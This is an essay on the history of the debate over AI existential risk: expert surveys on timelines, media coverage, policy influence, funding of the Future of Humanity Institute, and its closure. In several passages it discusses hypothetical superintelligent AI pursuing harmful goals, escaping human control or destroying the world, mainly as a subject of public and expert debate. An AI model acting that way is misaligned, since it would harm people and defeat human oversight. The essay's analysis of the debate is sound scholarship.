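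Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) opened its round-up with Etzioni's complaint that the dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". A very intelligent program might only answer questions and have no goals of its own. Bostrom told Khatchadourian it was "not so clear" that such a machine would be safer, since "there might be agent-like processes within it". Even if he was wrong about that, the difference between intelligence and autonomy makes people safer only as long as developers choose not to build autonomous systems, and by 2026 the leading companies were selling AI agents that worked on their own for hours.

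### Distraction and religion

Many researchers who took the ethics of AI seriously preferred to work on privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. Conitzer describes colleagues who wanted to reduce road deaths or improve health care and were tired of seeing pictures of the Terminator beside articles about AI. At the Phoenix conference, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, compared Bostrom's talk to responding to the discovery of DNA's structure by listing ways to abuse it. Conitzer thought this was an excellent point but added that it "cuts both ways", because there must also be risks that nobody has noticed yet.

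When Khatchadourian asked about this interest in practical ethics, Bostrom was dismayed. He feared that near-term problems would "swallow up" the long-term ones, though he allowed that it might be useful to build bridges between the two groups and treat their problems as part of a continuum. The people focused on near-term problems worried in turn that long-term ones would draw attention away from theirs. That objection has lasted. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie later argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that attention to extinction may keep people from dealing with AI's present dangers.

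This claim is about where attention and money go, and it could be true even if Bostrom was right about superintelligence. Conitzer's own grant is a small piece of evidence against it. Musk gave the money because he feared superintelligence, but Conitzer and a philosopher colleague used their share for near-term research on how a machine such as a self-driving car should make ethical decisions. The complaint is more plausible for news coverage, where space is more limited.

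Lanier had told Khatchadourian that the debate was really about religion, with people using an "end-of-days scenario" to cope with being human. Kelly also called belief in superhuman AI "akin to a religious belief", but he meant that it lacked evidence. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski went furthest. In a 2016 talk called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", he imagined visitors in strange robes who explain that a UFO is coming. He said their arguments might be hard to refute, but a sensible person would notice the robes and close the door. He thought the promises of immortality and the grandiosity of the people around superintelligence justified the same reaction.

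Cegłowski's argument fails as an attack on motives, because people can want to live forever and still be right about machines. It is better as a point about trust. Someone with no time to check an argument may reasonably look at who is making it, and strange associates are a bad sign. But the same test has to include everyone who makes the argument. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described the problem of specifying a machine's objectives in 1960, and Russell had no history in transhumanism. Cegłowski evidently didn't think these associations settled the matter, since he spent much of his talk on direct objections. For example, he used Stephen Hawking's inability to get an unwilling cat into its carrier to argue that intelligence doesn't guarantee control over others.

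### Who counts as an expert?

In January 2015, Popular Science complained that reporters kept quoting Musk and Hawking as authorities and had misread a mild open letter. Selman told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing but superintelligence. The magazine wrote that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were in the "extreme minority". After Musk announced his $10 million for FLI, it added an update conceding that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The BBC and CNET had still misdescribed the letter, although concern about superintelligence did lie behind it.

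The blog Slate Star Codex answered the point about authority in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which lists researchers who took the danger seriously, among them McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue. A list can show that such researchers exist, but not how common they are. Measuring that takes a survey, and three surveys from these years became part of the argument.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the results of a questionnaire from 2012 and 2013, the source of the dates in Bostrom's TED talk. Etzioni responded to it in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (September 2016) with a poll of AAAI fellows, whom the association honours for sustained contributions to the field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published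 at two leading machine-learning conferences.

| Survey | Invited | Answered | What had to arrive | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 549 | 170 (31%) | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical person | 50% chance by 2040 (median) |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers only | 100 | 29 (29%) | The same | 50% chance by 2050 (median) |
| Etzioni | 193 | 80 (41%) | An intellect much smarter than the best human brains | 7.5% within 25 years, 67.5% later, 25% never |
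| Grace and colleagues | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance within 45 years |

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents by what year they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that high-level machine intelligence exists, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They defined it as a machine able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". The overall medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Respondents also divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity, and on average gave a combined 31% to "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

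Those totals depend heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom asked. Of the 170 answers, 72 came from people at two Oxford conferences on general AI that the pair had organised or hosted, and these people were the most worried. The most-cited researchers put the chance of a bad outcome at 21%. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 non-respondents to see whether they were more sceptical, but got only three more answers.

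Etzioni's poll had one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the four answers as the next 10 years, 10 to 25 years, more than 25 years, and never. Nobody chose the next 10 years. Etzioni combined the "more than 25 years" and "never" responses and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He also objected that Bostrom's book omitted the response rates and question wording, although Müller and Bostrom's paper gives both.

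Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was annoyed to be counted as unworried. That November, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it was dangerous. The headline, they wrote, could just as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. Bostrom himself thought his survey's dates were too early.

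The two polls do agree about timing. The most-cited researchers in Bostrom's survey gave human-level AI an even chance only by 2050, and superintelligence an even chance of following within thirty years. People with those views would have ticked "more than 25 years" in 2016, meaning after 2041, and most of the fellows Etzioni polled did.

Dafoe and Russell made the stronger case, but they overstated it too. They wrote that more than half of the top 100 researchers who responded saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. Since 29 responded, that could be as few as 15 people. Etzioni was right that neither poll supported headlines about an imminent danger. In his published response he apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and all three agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

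Grace and colleagues ran the most careful of the surveys, although they were not neutral either. Three of the five, including Dafoe, were affiliated with FHI, and they thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work. They left the subject out of the invitation to avoid attracting only people with strong views. They defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked some respondents how likely HLMI was by a given year, and others for the year by which it would have a given probability.

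The forecasts depended heavily on wording. The researchers asked a smaller group when "all occupations are fully automatable", which is nearly the same as asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the even-chance date moved from 45 years away to 122. Forecasts also varied by where respondents had studied, with HLMI expected in 30 years by those who studied in Asia and 74 by those who studied in North America. Slate Star Codex noted that several experts were practically certain of HLMI by 2035, while others saw no more than a 20% chance by 2100. Because the answers differ so widely, their average is a weak forecast.

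On the questions about risk, Ng's camp and Russell's could each cite a majority of respondents. Respondents read an excerpt from Russell's case that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy per cent agreed that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Half rated the intelligence-explosion argument as unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5%, and 48% wanted society to give safety research more priority.

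### The forecasts ten years on

Some predictions about AI failed quickly. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, said that machines would need at least twenty more years to describe an image. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told Khatchadourian that the system had merely associated words with objects and understood nothing. He admitted that human intelligence might also be mere association, in which case he was wrong.

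Hinton took longer to change his mind. In 2015 he expected human-like AI "no sooner than 2070". Asterisk's *Why Worry?* noted that he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, went public with their concern in 2023. Hinton later put the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10–20%. He had doubted all along that people could control human-like AI, and mainly changed his view of how soon it might exist.

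The 2016 respondents expected AI to need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, and 43 years to do publishable mathematical research on its own. AI reached the Putnam standard within ten years. In 2025, experts still disagreed about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a $1 million reward, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI. Selman had suspected in 2015 that "fundamental barriers" might keep computers from becoming great programmers or mathematicians. By late 2026 AI was also writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

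The 2016 respondents predicted some milestones too late and others too early. They thought a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but none could. No machine in 2026 does every task better and more cheaply than people, so the main forecast cannot yet be judged.

Etzioni later named some warning signs for when people should worry about AI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them as self-driving cars, AI doctors, limited versions of the Turing test, and programs that formulate their own learning problems. Language models have since passed the limited Turing tests he had in mind, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, so by his own standard the subject is no longer too remote to study.

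Fast progress counts heavily against Ng's objection, which was about timing. But it doesn't make catastrophe likely, because progress in mathematics is no evidence that a superintelligent machine would have harmful goals or that people would fail to control it. Bostrom's example was a machine that destroys the world to settle the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came without any such disaster, though this doesn't refute him, since the AI involved was not superintelligent in his sense.

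Researchers' opinions have moved in much the same way. The median date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in the 2023 survey was 5%. Grace and colleagues had found the same figure for extremely bad outcomes in 2016, though the questions differed. When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no.

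## What counts, polls and institutional records show

The Future of Humanity Institute told its supporters that over 1,000 media pieces had covered its research in 2014. Its *Annual Review 2016* reports around 2,500 media mentions in 2016, according to Google News.

The figures show that FHI was in the news a lot, but little more. An institute that wants donations has a reason to count generously, and FHI gave no method for the 2014 figure. Google News may list an agency story once for every outlet that runs it. The figures also don't show that coverage more than doubled in two years, because the earlier one counts pieces about FHI's research and the later one counts any mention of FHI. A total of this size wasn't unusual. The Future of Life Institute's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015), claims well over 1,000 articles for FLI in its first full year.

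A press mention can also leave little impression on readers. FHI counted more than 100 articles about Armstrong and Orseau's "big red button" paper, but the BBC's headline, for example, named Google rather than FHI.

### Counting newspaper articles

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz searched all of the more than three million articles the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. They kept about 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how relevant and how optimistic each paragraph was, and ticked which of fifteen hopes and concerns it expressed, if any. One concern was loss of control, and the example given was Skynet, the rogue AI in the Terminator films.

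The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Much of that rise could have come before Bostrom's book, since the comparison is with the 1980s and not with 2013. One article that Fast and Horvitz quote to illustrate the fear dates from 2009 and describes computer scientists debating limits on research. Workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years of coverage, and a mention counted even if only one worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it counted were mistakes.

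Fast and Horvitz's firmest result is that the share of New York Times articles discussing AI began to climb steeply in late 2009, almost five years before "Superintelligence". They could not establish why, but named progress in deep learning and a front-page story about the 2009 Asilomar meeting as possible causes. Horvitz co-wrote the report on that meeting with Selman, so he was not a neutral judge of its importance. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

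In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) looked at more newspapers over a shorter period. They found 2,485 articles mentioning AI in five American dailies between January 2009 and September 2018, and sampled 399 of them in proportion to each year's and each newspaper's total. Three graduate students coded the sample for topic, tone, risks, benefits and kinds of source. Business was the main topic of about 35% of the sampled articles, science and technology of about 24%, and threats of about 9% (34 articles).

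The coders also scored how specifically each article discussed a risk. Articles were fairly concrete about misuse, lost jobs and privacy, and vaguer about threats to human existence and runaway machines. This fits the news stories of 2014 and 2015, which often reported that Musk or Hawking feared AI without explaining why a machine would do harm. But the study is a weak guide to those two years, because most of its sample comes from 2016 onwards and well over half of the articles Chuan and colleagues sampled from were in the New York Times.

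In Britain, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford analysed 760 articles about AI from six news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities (Gorey, 2019, *Should we believe the hype?*). Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

None of these results includes a figure for Bostrom. Fast and Horvitz coded ideas rather than people. Chuan and colleagues coded kinds of source, so they would presumably have counted a quotation from Bostrom, like one from any other ethicist, as coming from a "non-scientist expert". The Reuters figure for Musk is therefore the best available clue to who was most visible, and it agrees with Nerlich's impression of the British press. However, the articles are from 2018, after the period when Bostrom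 was most in the news, and some may have mentioned Musk because his company was developing self-driving cars, not because of extinction. Still, Musk appeared in one AI article in eight, and Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, is unlikely to have matched that.

People at the time tended to credit several people for drawing attention to AI risk. In December 2014 the World Economic Forum attributed the media's new interest in existential risk from AI to comments by Musk and Hawking and to Bostrom's book.

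### What polls can show

Chuan and colleagues report that in a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, more Americans were worried than enthusiastic about machines doing many human jobs, and 76% feared that robots and AI would increase inequality. About 60% were reluctant to use technologies such as driverless cars.

These worries are about work, fairness and road safety, and someone could hold all of them without ever having heard of superintelligence. The poll is good evidence that Americans were uneasy about AI by 2017, but it doesn't show that they were uneasy for Bostrom's reasons.

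Even a poll about extinction would not isolate the effect of the coverage, because between 2014 and 2017 people also watched films about AI, used voice assistants and read about jobs lost to automation. To separate these influences, a pollster would need to ask the same question before and after the coverage, and compare people who had seen it with similar people who had not. An experiment that showed randomly chosen people an article about Bostrom would be better, though it would measure the effect of one article and not of three years of news. Chuan and colleagues did not assume that coverage had caused anyone's opinions.

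FHI later surveyed the American public. Gorey reports that people considered university researchers the most trustworthy source of information about AI and trusted technology companies much less. So journalists most often quoted a group that readers trusted less. Trust in university researchers may have helped Bostrom, who spoke as an Oxford professor, although Gorey does not report that the survey asked about him.

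### Did the warnings change policy?

The most direct claim that public warnings about AI influenced government documents comes from Vassilis Galanos, who studies the sociology of technology. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) gives a chronology of warnings made between 2014 and 2018 and traces their impact on documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls people such as Hawking and Musk "expanding experts", undeniably expert in other fields but with questionable knowledge of AI. Actual AI experts were largely absent from the debate.

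Politicians almost certainly noticed the warnings. In the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) reports that proposals to regulate AI and robots often cited Hawking by name. Such citations are better evidence of influence than a coincidence of dates. But officials who have already decided to write about AI may quote Hawking simply because he is famous, and a chronology isn't enough to tell that apart from real influence.

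The thesis also oversimplifies the order of events. Galanos places the warnings by Hawking, Musk, Gates and Tegmark after the publication of Bostrom's book, but Hawking and Tegmark's article in the Independent came out before it. Russell, an AI researcher, co-wrote that article, so the warnings did include expertise in AI. Galanos does discuss Russell, as an example of a specialist who lends support to a famous outsider.

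Governments had other reasons to take an interest in AI, and the thesis describes one of the biggest. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne circulated a paper estimating how susceptible different jobs were to computerisation, and policymakers later used its alarming tables to justify regulating AI. The paper came from an Oxford programme on future technology that Sandberg includes in his history of FHI. He calls the paper's best-known claim, that 47% of jobs may be at risk, "widely cited (and misunderstood)". One of the most influential papers from FHI's surroundings was therefore about employment rather than superintelligence.

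Following a single decision is a better test of FHI's influence. In April and May 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt, an FHI researcher, gave written and oral evidence to the House of Commons science and technology committee. The committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published that October, recommended a standing commission on AI. According to FHI's annual review, the committee referred to Cotton-Barratt's evidence and cited a joint submission from FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a neighbouring charity, to support that recommendation. In January 2017 the government announced that it intended to create the commission.

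This is the clearest link between FHI and a government decision in these years, though Bostrom was not the witness. The account comes from FHI itself, and a committee that hears from many people usually has several reasons for its recommendations. A standing commission would be useful to anyone worried about jobs, privacy or bias, so the recommendation doesn't mean that MPs accepted the argument about superintelligence.

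FHI answered a White House request for information on the future of AI, and President Obama discussed Bostrom's work in an interview with Wired. Bostrom also spoke at the United Nations on 7 October 2015. Sandberg describes this as an invitation to address the 70th General Assembly, which sounds like a speech to heads of government. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter about FHI from a book on people who try to prevent catastrophes, however, Ough (2025) says that Bostrom briefed a UN committee.

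In 2016 FHI consulted with the British prime minister's office, the Finnish foreign ministry and the US Department of Defense, and received visitors from the French parliament and the office of Singapore's prime minister. Few philosophy research groups had such contacts. But the meetings show only that officials were willing to listen, and some were about biotechnology or foreign aid rather than AI.

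Galanos also points out that the new institutes were closely connected. Bostrom directed FHI, sat on the scientific advisory boards of both FLI and the Cambridge centre, and was a member of a fourth body, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. An official who consulted all four might think that four independent groups had reached the same conclusion, even though some of the same people were involved in each.

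### Money and staff

Musk's $10 million gave FLI the means to create a field of research almost overnight. About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, and in July 2015 FLI announced grants of about $7 million to 37 teams. (Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, also contributed to the programme.)

The New Yorker put FHI's share of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) grants at $1.5 million, while Sandberg writes that FHI researchers received $1.8 million. FLI's records show $1,500,000 for a strategic research centre under Bostrom, $227,212 for Owain Evans to study how machines could infer human values, and $119,670 for Cotton-Barratt to study uncertainty in AI safety, for a total of $1,846,882. FLI listed Cotton-Barratt under the Centre for Effective Altruism, but he also worked at FHI, so Sandberg probably counted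 all three grants and the New Yorker only Bostrom's.

Bostrom's centre received about a fifth of the money, more than four times as much as Russell, who received the largest ordinary project grant. FLI also funded two people who later criticised Bostrom in Phoenix. Dietterich received $200,000 to make AI systems more robust, and Vardi received $69,000 for a conference on AI and work.

Sandberg writes that FHI's funding rose substantially after the success of "Superintelligence", and his figures bear him out.

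| Source of FHI's money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2014 | £2.5 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| FLI grants | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The European Research Council added €2 million for a project on how to make decisions under extreme uncertainty. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors gave FHI in its first decade.

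Fame plausibly helped bring in Musk's money, since he had recommended Bostrom's book five months before he announced the donation. Open Philanthropy's founders could easily have found FHI without the publicity. They supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and Toby Ord, one of FHI's first researchers, had helped to start that movement. The book may still have persuaded them that AI deserved the money, but that would be an effect of its argument on a few donors more than of the publicity.

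FHI grew by a third in 2016, to around 24 people including associates and support staff, and reached about 40 shortly before the pandemic. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance, which became FHI's largest team. Many of the new staff therefore worked on how governments and companies should behave, which the news stories about killer robots had hardly covered.

### OpenAI and the other AI companies

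Many believed that "Superintelligence" had changed the minds of powerful people. The blog post *machine learning futures 6* (2016) said that the book had affected the thinking of politicians, physicists and business leaders as well as people in AI. Apart from Musk, the best-documented case among business leaders is Sam Altman. He was 29 and had just taken over Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups, when he wrote that the book was "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI (quoted in Ough). In December 2015 Altman and Musk launched OpenAI with several AI researchers.

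Two of OpenAI's founders had publicly praised Bostrom's book before the company existed. Their praise is good evidence that the book informed their thinking about AI risk, but much weaker evidence that they would not have started OpenAI without it. Musk had been worried about AI before the book came out. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, had a different motive according to the history that Galanos cites. He wanted a laboratory free of corporate pressure that would give away its research, so that anyone could compete with Google and Facebook. This motive concerned who should have the technology rather than Bostrom's question of whether anyone could control it. In April 2016 Bostrom finished a paper on the strategic implications of openness in AI development.

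If the book did influence Altman, it may not have had the effect Bostrom wanted. Ough suggests that Altman and other company heads might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Nobody can test this, but the worry is reasonable, because a reader who accepts that superintelligence would be enormously powerful could conclude that he should build it before somebody else does.

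FHI's influence on the companies' technical work is easier to document, because one can follow particular people from the institute to the companies. In 2016 FHI researchers held weekly meetings and monthly seminars on AI safety with DeepMind. Jan Leike joined FHI that year and soon moved to DeepMind while remaining an FHI associate. Ough writes that Leike and Paul Christiano, who had also spent time at FHI, went on to help create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Every major language model has since relied on this method. Other researchers also contributed to it, and FHI can't take credit for everything its former staff did.

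### The closure of FHI

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, and Sandberg's report describes them at length. Getting one small, already approved grant into FHI's account took reading and writing 308 emails. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, so researchers left and FHI could not replace them. Much of the £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

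Sandberg accepts part of the blame, writing that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages. Some former colleagues were harsher. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Cotton-Barratt criticised Bostrom's management when resigning in 2021.

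In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He did so because he expected Émile Torres, a critic of his who co-wrote the history with Beard, to publish it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom told Ough that the university had said it closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage it, and had said that the email played no part. In its public statement, Oxford said only that it had considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research".

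The Guardian reported FHI's closure under the headline "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher". Ough thought this gave a lot of weight to a single donation. The headline, published ten years after Musk's tweet, included his name but not Bostrom's or FHI's.
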